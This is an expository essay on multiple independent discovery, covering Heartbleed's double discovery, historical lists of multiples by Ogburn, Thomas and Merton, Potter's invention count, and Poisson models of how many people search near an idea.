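# Simultaneous independent discovery as evidence of how many people are searching near each idea

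## What counts as a simultaneous discovery and why its frequency matters

A simultaneous or multiple discovery is one that two or more people make without knowing of each other's work. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Scholars have listed such cases since at least the nineteenth century, and software companies now have records of flaws that two people reported separately. The frequency of these repeats is evidence of how many people are searching near a given idea, which nobody can observe directly.

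### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a software library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. On the last day of 2011, its developers accepted a change that added the "heartbeat", a way for one computer to check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check that the stated length was correct. Anyone who sent a single word but gave its length as thousands of characters got back the word plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. That could include passwords or the private keys that prove a site's identity. The faulty version was released on 14 March 2012, and nobody reported the mistake for two years. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, estimated that half a million websites used the software.

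Neel Mehta of Google's security team then found it around 21 March 2014, while reading the code line by line, and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it on 3 April. According to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*, they were adding a feature to their automated testing tool, tried it on the heartbeat, and noticed that one reply was unusually large. Eronen (2014), who worked on the case at Finland's national cyber security centre, told a public mailing list that Codenomicon had found it independently at about 09:30 that morning.

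*Heartbleed* (Sovanto, 2014), a set of slides by a colleague at the centre, gives the rest of the timeline. By 02:45 the next morning the centre's staff had extracted a private key in their own tests. They sent OpenSSL a detailed report at 18:19 on 7 April. The OpenSSL developers already had Mehta's report and had begun to suspect that someone was leaking it to outsiders. When another report arrived, they judged it too risky to wait and published at about 21:00 that evening.

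The second find came about 13 days after Mehta's discovery. Schneier, who calls the timing "an odd coincidence," places the finds two days apart, but that counts from Mehta's report. A gap of 13 days is still very short compared with the two years before it. The faulty version had been in use for 737 days when Mehta found the flaw. If people had been finding it at a steady rate of once every 737 days, the chance of another find within the next 13 days would have been under 2 percent. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single case that became famous partly because the timing was so odd, but it does suggest that the rate had not been steady.

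Mehta first spoke about the bug on a security podcast, in Gray and Boileau's episode *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*. According to a news report on the interview, *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), his "main reason" for looking was that other researchers had just found serious flaws in similar encryption software, one in Apple's in February and one in the GnuTLS library in March. Sovanto names the same two flaws and says that recent events push researchers towards similar targets. So Mehta and Codenomicon were independent in that neither knew of the other's find, but the same news may well have made both more likely to find the bug.

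Others may have found the flaw earlier. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of it for a long time and had used it, which the agency denied. Mehta thought the story unlikely, but added that nobody may ever know. The count of two therefore includes only the finders who came forward.

### The terms and the inference

A discovery that two or more people or teams make independently is usually called a *multiple*, a term from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. A multiple with two finders is a doublet, and one with three is a triplet. A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known finder. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, did not require the discoveries to be close in time, so a scientist who unknowingly repeats a result from years earlier has also produced a multiple.

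A *searcher* is a person, team or AI system looking where an idea could be found. The *rediscovery rate* is the share of discoveries in a defined set that a second party independently makes within a stated time. The *observation window* is the period in which a second discovery can still count. It usually ends when someone publishes the discovery or, for a software flaw, releases a fix. After that, other searchers read about the idea and have no reason to look for it.

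Heartbleed's window ran for about 17 days, from 21 March to 7 April, and Codenomicon found the flaw on the thirteenth day. If OpenSSL had published on 2 April, the day after Mehta's report, Codenomicon's engineers would have learned of the flaw from the news, and the discovery would have been recorded as a singleton. A singleton is a *forestalled multiple* if others would have made the discovery had the first announcement not stopped them. A list of discoveries cannot show directly how many of its singletons are forestalled multiples.

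The last term is the *mean number of finders*, written μ (mu). It is the average number of independent finders per findable idea, including ideas that nobody finds. μ can therefore be less than one, unlike the average number of finders per discovery.

If second finders are common and turn up soon after the first, many people must be searching near each idea. The first finder then has a short *lead time*, the interval before the next independent discovery.

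How often people independently discover the same thing matters for government policy on software flaws. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw its agencies have found or keep it secret and use it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that secrecy does more harm when somebody else is likely to find the same flaw and use it against American citizens. The frequency of rediscovery also bears on an older dispute in the study of innovation. Clancy describes this dispute in *How common is independent discovery?* as a disagreement over whether ideas come mainly from the creativity of particular people or are "in the air", open to anyone with the right background.

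The frequency of multiples is an imperfect measure of how many people are searching, because it also depends on how easy the idea is to find. Merton's explanation is that multiples occur when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Only the second condition concerns the number of searchers. Better tools can make an idea so easy that a handful of people all find it, and the resulting rate could look much like the rate for a hard idea that many people are pursuing.

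### What a rate depends on

To interpret a rediscovery rate, a reader needs to know which discoveries were counted, how similar two discoveries had to be to count as the same, and how far apart in time they could be. An invented example shows how much each criterion matters.

Suppose a company logs 20 flaws that outside testers reported in its software over a year. It counts every flaw, and it treats two reports as a match only if they concern the same faulty line of code and arrive within 30 days of each other. Under these rules, two of the 20 flaws have a second finder, so the rate is 10 percent. Changing one rule at a time would show how the rate depends on each.

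| Rules | Flaws counted | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Count only the serious flaws | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Treat closely related faults as the same flaw | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Keep the window open for 90 days | 20 | 5 | 25% |

In the second row, dropping the minor flaws raises the rate because both flaws with two finders are serious, so only the total shrinks. In the third, the looser standard merges two pairs of entries filed by different testers, so there are fewer flaws and more multiples. In the last, three more testers reach flaws that others had already found, between day 31 and day 90. The rate ranges from 10 to 40 percent across the rows, even though the testers and everything they did are the same in each.

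Real counts involve the same choices. Herr and colleagues mostly restrict theirs to flaws that the software's makers rated high or critical, partly because the records for those are better, and they acknowledge that this makes the result less general. The restriction could matter a lot. Clancy concludes that in science, independent discovery is relatively common for ideas already known to be big and less common for the rest. A list of famous discoveries and a random sample of journal articles would then give different rates even if the same people had produced both.

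It is easiest to tell whether two discoveries are the same in software, where two reports can identify the same missing check, as they did with Heartbleed. Even there, duplicates need checking. In the public records for Google's Chrome browser, Herr and colleagues found a flaw with two later reports marked as duplicates. They counted neither, because one concerned a different piece of software and nobody could reproduce the other. They also had to decide who counts as a separate finder, because Google's automated testing system sometimes files the same flaw more than once. The first version of their paper had wrongly included some of those repeats. Removing them and adding records that had since become available lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox. Scientific theories are even harder to compare, because two people can arrive at overlapping ideas that differ in scope, proof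 or notation.

The two literatures differ widely on how far apart in time two finds can be and still count as simultaneous. Merton accepts finds separated by years, while Herr and colleagues stop counting when the flaw becomes public. They have a good reason to want some limit, because they suggest it is reasonable to assume that any flaw will have several finders over a long enough period. On that assumption, a rate with no time limit would drift towards 100 percent for everything and could not be used to judge how crowded the search is.

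Their rate also records only whether anyone else found a flaw. If one of ten flaws has a second report, the rate is 10 percent, and it stays at 10 percent if ten more people report that same flaw. This is a sensible way to estimate whether somebody else will find a flaw, but it omits information about how many people were looking.

### Blindfolded men picking apples

Once the counting rules are fixed, we can ask how many multiples chance alone should produce. Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, illustrates the answer with 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men under it. Each man reaches up at random for one apple, and several may reach for the same one. The apples represent undiscovered ideas, and the men represent searchers.

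If 1,000 men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, only about 368 apples go to exactly one man. Any given man misses a particular apple 999 times out of 1,000, so the chance that all 1,000 men miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368. About 368 apples therefore stay on the tree, and two or more men reach for each of the remaining 264 or so.

This pattern is the *Poisson distribution*, which gives the number of successes to expect when many independent attempts each have a small chance. Here a success is a hand landing on one particular apple. The average is one hand per apple (μ = 1), but the hands aren't spread evenly because no man knows where the others are reaching.

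Multiples, the apples that more than one man reaches for, make up 26 percent of all the apples in this orchard and 42 percent of the 632 that somebody picks. Only 368 of the men have an apple to themselves, and the other 63 percent share one. All three percentages are correct, and which one is relevant depends on the question. A historian working from a list of known discoveries sees only the picked apples, so the relevant figure is 42 percent. A scientist wondering whether a rival has the same result is like one of the men, so the relevant figure is 63 percent.

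With an average of one man per apple, four in ten picked apples have more than one finder, so a large share of multiples doesn't require a large crowd. The share still depends on the number of men, rising from about 23 percent with 500 to about 69 percent with 2,000. We can therefore use the formulas of the Poisson model to estimate the number of searchers from the rediscovery rate.

The estimate depends on the assumption that Price's men can't see which apples hang low or hear anyone call out that a branch is worth trying. The Apple and GnuTLS flaws gave roughly that kind of signal to people who study encryption software. Some ideas are also much easier to find than others, or attract many more searchers, which this report calls *unequal findability*. Suppose the 1,000 men can reach only the lower 500 apples. Of the apples that anyone picks, about 69 percent will be picked by two or more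 men. The percentage would be the same with 2,000 men spread over the whole tree, so someone who knew only that percentage could not tell which of the two had happened.

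## Historical lists of multiple discoveries

The scholars who first compiled lists of discoveries made independently by more than one person didn't also count the discoveries made by only one. Their lists therefore contain many examples but can't show what share of all discoveries had more than one finder. The lists still matter because they led to the claim that other people were close to making almost every discovery.

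In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber listed several examples, including the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in the same summer. Five years later the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a much longer list, of 148 cases, and used it to argue that inventions are inevitable. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, their article holds that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is, though nobody can know it in advance.

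### How Ogburn and Thomas built their list

Thomas compiled the list from histories of practical mechanical inventions and of sciences ranging from astronomy to psychology. Nearly all the cases come from the last few centuries. Where the histories disagreed, the pair followed the usual view. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution of 1571 and William Harvey's of 1616 seemed too different to count as one discovery. They kept some other doubtful cases, putting a question mark beside a name or writing "claimed by" where the dispute was ongoing.

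About 90 of the 148 entries have two finders and about 35 have three. The telescope has the most, with nine claimants. In 76 of the two-finder entries, both finders have a date. About half of those pairs fall in the same year or in neighbouring years, and about a quarter are ten or more years apart. These six entries show the range:

| Discovery | Finders and dates in the 1922 list | First to last |
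|---|---|---|
| The planet Neptune | Adams (1845), Le Verrier (1845) | Same year |
| Telephone | Bell (1876), Gray (1876) | Same year |
| Conservation of energy | Mayer (1843); Joule, Helmholtz, Colding and Thomson (all 1847) | 4 years |
| Laws of heredity | Mendel (1865); de Vries, Correns and Tschermak (all 1900) | 35 years |
| Nebular hypothesis, that the solar system formed from a cloud | Kant (1755), Laplace (1796) | 41 years |
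| The "parallel angle" of non-Euclidean geometry | Saccheri (1733), Lobachevsky (1840) | 107 years |

The first two are what most people mean by simultaneous discovery. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unseen planet must be, within months of each other, and Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray. Pairs this close suggest that several people were working on the problem at the time. In the geometry entry, the second finder came 107 years after the first, so there may have been hardly anyone looking in between. The longest gap is for the principle of hydrostatics, which the list credits to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin in 1608, more than 1,800 years later.

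Heredity is the most informative of the six. Other scientists took so little notice of Gregor Mendel's published results that independent rediscovery remained possible for 35 years. For most of that time nobody is known to have repeated the discovery, and then three people did so in 1900. That pattern would be very unlikely if the rate of discovery had been low and constant. Either many more people had started working on heredity by then or the problem had become much easier, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

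The list also mixes finished work with sketches. Ogburn and Thomas called this their most serious difficulty, and gave the example of the nebular hypothesis, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in more scientific detail than Immanuel Kant had.

### Why they thought inventions inevitable

Ogburn held that an invention needs able people and a sufficient stock of knowledge and tools, which he called the cultural base. He granted that inventors have more natural ability than most people. But any large population contains a few people of great ability, and he thought their proportion could well stay the same over long periods. So a rise in the number of inventions needn't mean that people have become cleverer.

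The cultural base does change. Nobody could build a wheeled machine before the wheel existed, and a modern printing press depends on thousands of earlier inventions. Ogburn argued that need alone isn't enough, because people in earlier times needed faster transport and ways to keep babies alive at least as badly as people did in 1922. But once boats and steam engines existed, he thought it highly probable that somebody would combine them. His best evidence for this was multiples, in which two inventors with different minds and lives shared a cultural base and arrived at the same invention.

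Ogburn was less sure that the base determines when an invention appears. The aeroplane needed an engine that was both light and powerful, but he couldn't say why it came when it did and not ten years earlier. The wheel was harder to explain, because people had very probably invented it only once, and he doubted that rolling logs and domesticated animals were enough to account for it. He answered that other conditions, perhaps certain cutting tools or the right kind of ground, must have been missing elsewhere, and that "chance" is a name for conditions we haven't identified. This could well be true of the wheel, but the same argument could explain away any invention that didn't appear when expected.

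The argument makes inevitability depend on there being enough able people at work, but Ogburn didn't try to say how many would be enough.

### Merton's forestalled multiples

Forty years later, Merton complained that people as different as Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein had noticed multiples, but hardly anyone had yet studied them systematically. He and his colleague Elinor Barber therefore picked 264 multiples to examine closely (at least one later account gives 261).

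One of their first results was that fights over who had been first became less common. Of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 92 percent led to strenuous disputes. The figure was 72 percent for the eighteenth century, 74 percent for the first half of the nineteenth, 59 percent for the second half and 33 percent for the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that scientists may have grown more aware that, with so many investigators in every field, someone else was likely to make the same discovery. If he was right, the decline is indirect evidence that the search was becoming more crowded. The decline could also reflect which early cases left records. A quarrel leaves letters and pamphlets for historians to find, whereas two people who quietly reached the same result in 1650 may have left no trace of it. The early cases in any collection would then be disproportionately the ones people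 fought over.

In a 1961 paper, Merton argued that it is singletons, not multiples, that need special explanation, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, most singletons are forestalled multiples.

The best evidence for this comes from unpublished discoveries. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, did not publish many of his results, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* reports Merton's point that later scientists rediscovered them. Had Cavendish published, at least some of these discoveries would presumably have been recorded as singletons.

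Merton also argued that scientists care so much about priority because they expect to be beaten, which the historian of science John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments. Scientists keep early work secret and rush into print. Merton found the same worry in 1828 and 1829, when followers of the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon described men of science as haunted by the thought that a competitor might be working in the same field. In a survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked second to curiosity as a motive for work.

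Scientists' fear that a rival will publish first is better evidence of how many people are searching near an idea than it may seem, because scientists know their own fields and have some idea who else is close. But they can be wrong about a rival's progress, and the fear is presumably strongest where people are already racing towards a known goal. It provides little evidence about ideas nobody had thought to look for.

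Another complication is that a researcher can help bring a rival close to a discovery, as Sigmund Freud did with cocaine. In 1884 Freud wrote to his fiancée that any number of other people might already be experimenting with the drug. He then broke off the work to visit her, and while he was away Carl Koller carried out the decisive experiments on cocaine as a local anaesthetic. Freud had been right that someone else was close, but Merton relates that Koller was a friend and that Freud had talked to him about cocaine before leaving.

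### Genius as many searchers in one person

Merton thought great scientists matter even though others would eventually make the same discoveries, because it would take a whole group of people to make them all. Suppose one physicist makes six discoveries, and six colleagues would each have made one of them some years later. Each discovery is then a forestalled multiple, but the physicist has done the work of six people sooner than they would have.

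His evidence was partly that undoubted geniuses were involved in a large number of multiples. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who makes many discoveries will appear in many multiples even if each of their discoveries is no more likely than anyone else's to be made independently by another person. Historians have also read famous scientists' papers far more closely than other scientists' papers, so they are more likely to notice multiples that involve famous scientists.

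Critics also object that a ripe intellectual climate doesn't explain why one person in it achieved so much. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, gives the example of Einstein, who published five groundbreaking papers in 1905. Defenders reply that without Einstein the same results would have taken more time and more people. The two sides are closer than they seem, since both allow that the individual makes a difference, which the defenders in effect describe as how much later the results would have come without him.

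Merton's account implies that a count of searchers can't treat them as interchangeable. One Einstein might have the same chance of finding a given idea as a dozen ordinary physicists, and a record of who found what would not show which of them had been looking.

Lists of multiple discoveries also leave out the people who looked and failed. Merton saw that historians usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it, so nobody can say how many people a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. Governments in his day worried about paying for the same research twice, but he thought a funder who cut the number of teams on a hard problem to one might save money and lose the discovery, at least for some time. He also pointed out that a second discovery can be useful even when the first has been published, because scientists may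 have overlooked the first, as they did with Mendel's.

### Objections to the lists

Clancy objects that the lists show several people can have the same idea but don't show how common that is. The 148 multiples would be about half of the discoveries if the histories that Thomas read described 300, but about 1 percent if they described 15,000.

Ogburn gave part of an answer in 1922. He agreed that one could compile a striking list of inventions made only once, but said it would prove little, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something widely known. This is the same idea as Merton's forestalled multiple, and it is a fair reason not to treat every singleton as evidence against multiples, but it doesn't supply the missing total.

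Other critics doubt that the people in an entry found the same thing. With a broad enough label, almost any two pieces of work can count as a multiple. One of the 148 entries is "flying machine", which Ogburn and Thomas credit to the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley "and others", with dates from 1893 to 1901. If the discovery is controlled, powered flight with a pilot on board, nobody had made it by 1901.

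The same problem can also arise from splitting, as in two entries on energy. One lists five finders for the law that energy is never created or destroyed. The next lists four for the mechanical equivalent of heat, the fixed amount of work that produces a given amount of heat. Julius Robert Mayer and James Joule are in both. Someone who thinks these are two parts of one discovery would merge the entries into a single multiple with seven finders. Working from the same historical facts, someone who looks closely at what each man measured or argued might instead divide them into several smaller discoveries, some of them singletons.

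X-rays are harder to classify because several people saw the evidence before anyone recognised it. Ione describes how two men in Pennsylvania made X-ray pictures six years before Wilhelm Röntgen and filed them away. William Crookes noticed that photographic plates fogged near the vacuum tube he had invented, and complained to the manufacturer that the plates were defective. Only Röntgen investigated the effect. X-rays are a multiple if seeing the effect counts as discovery, but a singleton if the discoverer must also understand that there is something to explain.

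I don't expect any definition to settle every such case, but the objection is weaker for some entries than for others. Adams and Le Verrier predicted the same planet. Charles Darwin was struck by how closely Alfred Russel Wallace's theory matched his own, down to terms that Darwin was using as chapter headings, although they had done fieldwork in different parts of the world. Near misses are also some evidence of how many people are searching. The men in Pennsylvania may not deserve credit for X-rays, but their case shows that Röntgen wasn't the only person in a position to find them.

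Independence is just as hard to establish. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which people forget having read an idea and later take it for their own. His example is the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who co-wrote a 1956 textbook that numbered each table by the page it was on. An economist wrote to tell him that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his own office and that he might have looked at it once and forgotten. He couldn't tell whether he had thought of the idea independently, and a historian working from published books would have little chance of finding out.

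Another weakness of Merton's general claim is that hardly anything could count against it. A discovery made by two people is a multiple, and one made and announced by a single person counts as a forestalled multiple. If one person makes a discovery and keeps it secret, and nobody repeats it, a later repeat could still make it a multiple, because Merton set no time limit. Cavendish's papers are the right kind of test, because an unpublished result leaves others free to find it. But a fair test would need a full set of hidden discoveries, including those that nobody ever repeated, which historians are least likely to learn about.

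A more modest version of the claim would be easier to check. The legal scholar Lemley says in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams arrived at almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the true singletons often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. If he is right, singletons should be rare among solutions to problems that many people were trying to solve, and more common among things that somebody stumbled on. Checking even the "almost all" requires a list compiled without regard to the number of inventors.

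### Potter's count of major inventions

Brian Potter took that approach in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), published in his newsletter Construction Physics. He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes only those that reliable sources credit with a profound, global and lasting effect. He kept the roughly 190 from 1800 to 1970, reasoning that records of earlier inventions are patchy and that historians may not have caught up with later ones. He then looked for other inventors of each, and his total includes the inventions for which he found only one inventor.

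He sorted what he found into three grades:

- **Description.** Somebody else had described the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs, though he probably never built one.
- **Serious effort.** Somebody else had tried to make it by a plausible route. Wilhelm Ostwald attempted to produce ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did successfully.
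- **Success or near-success.** Somebody else had a version that worked or came close. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both made light bulbs, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

Potter tried to exclude copies. He did not count Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber as a second invention, because Hancock apparently began work on it only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. He did not exclude people merely for knowing that others were working on the same problem, and he generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent. He published his classifications so that readers could check them.

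Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 percent) had another effort of some kind. The other effort was a success or near-success in 72 cases (38 percent of the 190), while the other 33 cases had only descriptions or failed attempts. The rate therefore depends heavily on which efforts a reader counts, and even 55 percent is far below Lemley's "almost all". The 85 inventions with no known second effort may include forestalled multiples, but may also include some that would have taken much longer without their inventor.

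Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, though successes and near-successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century. He also found little difference between chemical, mechanical, electrical and other kinds of invention, beyond what chance could produce in groups this small. A steady rate is a little surprising if the number of inventors matters most, since there were surely many more of them in 1970 than in 1800. The number of problems worth working on may have grown too, keeping the number of people working on each one about the same.

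His examples also show that a list of finders can greatly understate the number of searchers. Ogburn and Thomas name two inventors of the mechanical reaper, Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick, but according to Potter, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build one between 1786 and 1831. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. Because corrosion was an expensive problem everywhere, many people were looking for a steel that didn't rust, and others would have seen its value if they came across it by accident.

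Both figures describe inventions that turned out to be extremely important. Potter suspects that this is why they are so much higher than the rates Clancy gives for ordinary papers and patents, which are mostly in the single digits. Important problems attract more people. Historians also write more about important inventions, so their forgotten rivals are easier to find. Potter wanted to repeat the exercise with lesser inventions, but doubted that enough records exist.

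He offers one piece of evidence about ideas whose importance nobody saw at first, which should attract fewer searchers and be easier to miss. His list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, alongside inventions that people badly wanted at the time, such as the miners' safety lamp, and the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't calculate separate rates for the two groups. The evidence is also limited because a list of historic inventions can't include an idea that everybody missed.

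## The Poisson model of multiple discovery

A probability model can use the discoveries people made to estimate how many ideas everyone missed. Price's blindfolded men follow such a model. It estimates μ, the mean number of finders per idea, from the numbers of doublets, triplets and larger multiples on a list. The model fits the doublets and triplets closely but the largest multiples poorly, and researchers disagree about what either result means.

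### From many small chances to one formula

Suppose n people are searching near an idea, and each has the same small chance p of finding it, whatever the others do. The chance that k particular people find it and the other n − k miss it is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose those k people, so the chance of exactly k finders is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

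Two approximations simplify this when n is large and p is small. The number of ways to choose the k people is close to n^k / k!, because taking a few people out of a large group hardly shrinks it. The chance that everyone else misses is close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. Writing μ for np, the average number of finders, gives the Poisson formula:

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

The model combines the number of people and each person's chance of finding an idea into a single mean, μ. Ten people with a one-in-ten chance each would leave 35 percent of ideas unfound and turn 26 percent into multiples, almost the same as Price's 1,000 men. From a count of finders we can therefore estimate μ at best, and we need further information to work out the number of searchers.

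The formula still holds when the searchers' chances differ, as long as nobody's chance is large, and μ is the sum of all the chances. If one Einstein with twelve times an ordinary physicist's chance replaces twelve ordinary physicists, μ stays the same and the expected number of doublets or triplets hardly changes.

The formula also gives the share of discoveries that are multiples. At least one person finds an idea with probability 1 − e^(−μ), and exactly one person does with probability μe^(−μ). Singletons are therefore μ / (e^μ − 1) of all the ideas that anyone finds, and the share of multiples is

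1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

The share of discoveries that are multiples is 42 percent when μ = 1, as in Price's orchard. For small μ the share is roughly μ/2, so with an average of one finder per ten ideas, about 5 percent of discoveries are multiples.

| μ | Ideas nobody finds | Ideas with one finder | Ideas with two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries | Triplets per 100 doublets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
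| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% | 17 |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 33 |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% | 67 |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% | 100 |

### Estimating μ without the failures

Every entry on the historical lists has at least two finders, so the average number of finders per entry does not equal μ. The average multiple has about 2.2 finders when μ is 0.5 and only about 2.9 when μ is 2.

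The last column of the table avoids this problem. Under a single Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals μ/3, and quadruplets divided by triplets equals μ/4. The total number of ideas cancels out of both ratios, so it doesn't matter that the list omits most of them.

Ogburn and Thomas's published list has about 90 doublets and 35 triplets. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so μ is about 1.2. The model also predicts 2/μ singletons for every doublet and 1/μ unfound ideas for every singleton, or roughly 150 singletons and 130 ideas that nobody found. Both numbers are extrapolations, since no historian counted either group.

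These estimates are also sensitive to gaps in the records. If the histories Thomas read had missed half of all doublets but none of the triplets, the true μ would be about 0.6, and the share of ideas that nobody found would rise from 31 to 56 percent. Such a gap is quite likely, because a discovery with many claimants leaves more traces than one with two.

### Simonton's case for chance

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes the main attempts to fit the model in *Abstracts 1-199*, summaries of his own papers. In 1978 he compared the model with the lists of multiples compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. The Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two finders, three finders and so on. He added that the lists may greatly understate the number of multiples, particularly those with few finders.

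In a 1986 paper, Simonton covered those two lists and a third that he had compiled himself. He estimated the chance that nobody finds a given idea at more than one third, which puts μ below about 1.1. The rough calculation from Ogburn and Thomas's doublets and triplets gives a slightly higher μ. Simonton called unfound ideas "nulltons", and by his estimates both nulltons and singletons outnumber multiples.

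Simonton took these results as evidence against the theory that discoveries come from the *zeitgeist*, or spirit of the times. An article in The Psychologist illustrates that theory with the light bulb, since Edison and Swan both patented their lamps in 1879. But the Poisson model produces many such pairs by chance alone. With μ at 1, about 29 percent of the ideas that are discovered have exactly two finders, while more than a third of all ideas have none.

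The zeitgeist theory can explain any single pair more easily than it can explain the ratio of doublets to triplets on the lists. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, so that somebody found 95 percent of the available ideas, μ would be about 3, and there would be as many triplets as doublets. Ogburn and Thomas list roughly five doublets for every two triplets, and any doublets missing from the histories would make the true ratio even higher. Simonton concluded that scientific and technical progress is largely indeterminate.

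This is a good argument against the claim that several people were about to make almost every discovery, but a weaker one against the claim that somebody would have made each discovery eventually. In Price's model the men all reach for their apples at once, whereas the first announcement usually ends a real search. If the next finder would typically have needed another 20 years, that announcement would prevent most multiples, and μ would look low even for an idea that was certain to be found within a generation. Merton had also limited his own claim, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that researchers had yet to identify properly.

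Simonton's own simulations also weaken the estimate that more than a third of ideas go unfound. In another 1986 paper he built six Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer plays out a random process many times and counts the results. All six began with the same chance mechanism, and he then added complications: searchers used up the available ideas, they told each other about successes and failures, and some attempts had better odds than others. The simulations produced similar relative numbers of doublets, triplets and larger multiples, but different numbers of ideas that nobody found. A model can therefore fit the recorded multiples and still give the wrong number of unfound ideas.

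The Poisson distribution alone can't support his 1978 argument against the "great genius" theory. He argued that luck matters so much that this theory is no more tenable than the theory that social conditions determine discoveries. But a field with a few brilliant searchers and many ordinary ones produces almost the same Poisson counts as a field of equally able searchers. Only a searcher with a large chance of finding each idea would noticeably change the pattern.

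Simonton had other evidence from 1979, when he tested the chance, zeitgeist and genius theories on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He examined the distribution of multiples, both overall and within disciplines, and whether a scientist's eminence was related to taking part in multiples and to making the discovery first. The chance theory did best, followed by the zeitgeist theory. The eminence tests are more relevant to the genius theory because they compare individual people, not just the number of finders per idea.

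Simonton (2004) later drew on all of these explanations in *Creativity in Science*, arguing that scientists make discoveries through a partly random process of combining ideas. In his account, logic, genius and the zeitgeist matter mainly because they help or constrain that process. This seems more plausible than choosing just one explanation. A new instrument could raise everyone's chance of a discovery, and a very able person could have a better chance than colleagues, but who makes it and whether anyone else does would still depend on luck.

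### Too many finders in the tail

The Poisson model can fit well overall and still be far off for the rare multiples with many finders. The numbers of doublets and triplets in Ogburn and Thomas's list imply a μ of about 1.2. At that μ, the list should have about 13 entries with four or more finders, but it has about 23. It also includes nine claimants for the telescope, and at the same μ only about one list in 700 of this size would include a discovery with exactly nine finders.

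A model can underpredict the tail and still account for almost all of the variation. For example, if the predicted counts are 90, 35 and 13 and the actual counts are 90, 35 and 23, the prediction accounts for about 96 percent of the variation among the actual counts. Most of that variation is the steep drop from doublets to everything else, so the measure gives little weight to the tail. The first two counts also match automatically, because they were used to estimate μ.

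Merton's collection allows a similar test. Price's orchard of 1,000 apples happens to produce about 264 multiples, the same number that Merton examined, so the two sets of counts are directly comparable. The usual breakdown of Merton's set is 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 17 quadruplets, which leaves 17 larger multiples. These counts are somewhat uncertain, since even the total differs between accounts.

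| Number of finders | Price's orchard (μ = 1) | Merton's multiples, on the usual breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The model appears to fit the first three rows, but if the breakdown is right, they imply two different values of μ. The ratio of triplets to doublets gives 3 × 51/179, or about 0.86, while the ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives 4 × 17/51, or about 1.33. Under a single Poisson distribution, the two values should be the same apart from chance. The rise is not strong evidence by itself, because a handful of extra quadruplets could produce it. The last row is much harder to attribute to chance, because the model predicts about 4 multiples with five or more finders if μ is 1, and only 2 if μ is 0.86.

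Part of the excess could come from historians counting people who were not independent inventors, as may be true of some of the telescope's nine claimants. If this inflated the largest entries, the real distribution could be closer to Poisson than the one in the lists.

More recent data, however, have the same long tail. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared Poisson curves with four sets of multiples. Two were historical collections, Merton's 264 and a set of 1,434 that they credit to Simonton, who had analysed a much smaller set in 1979. The third contained 880 cases that earlier researchers had found by matching similar structures in a public protein database, and the fourth contained 624 that Li and colleagues identified among scientific papers. In all four, discoveries with many finders were too common for a Poisson distribution, and their frequency fell more like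 a power law, which has a much longer tail.

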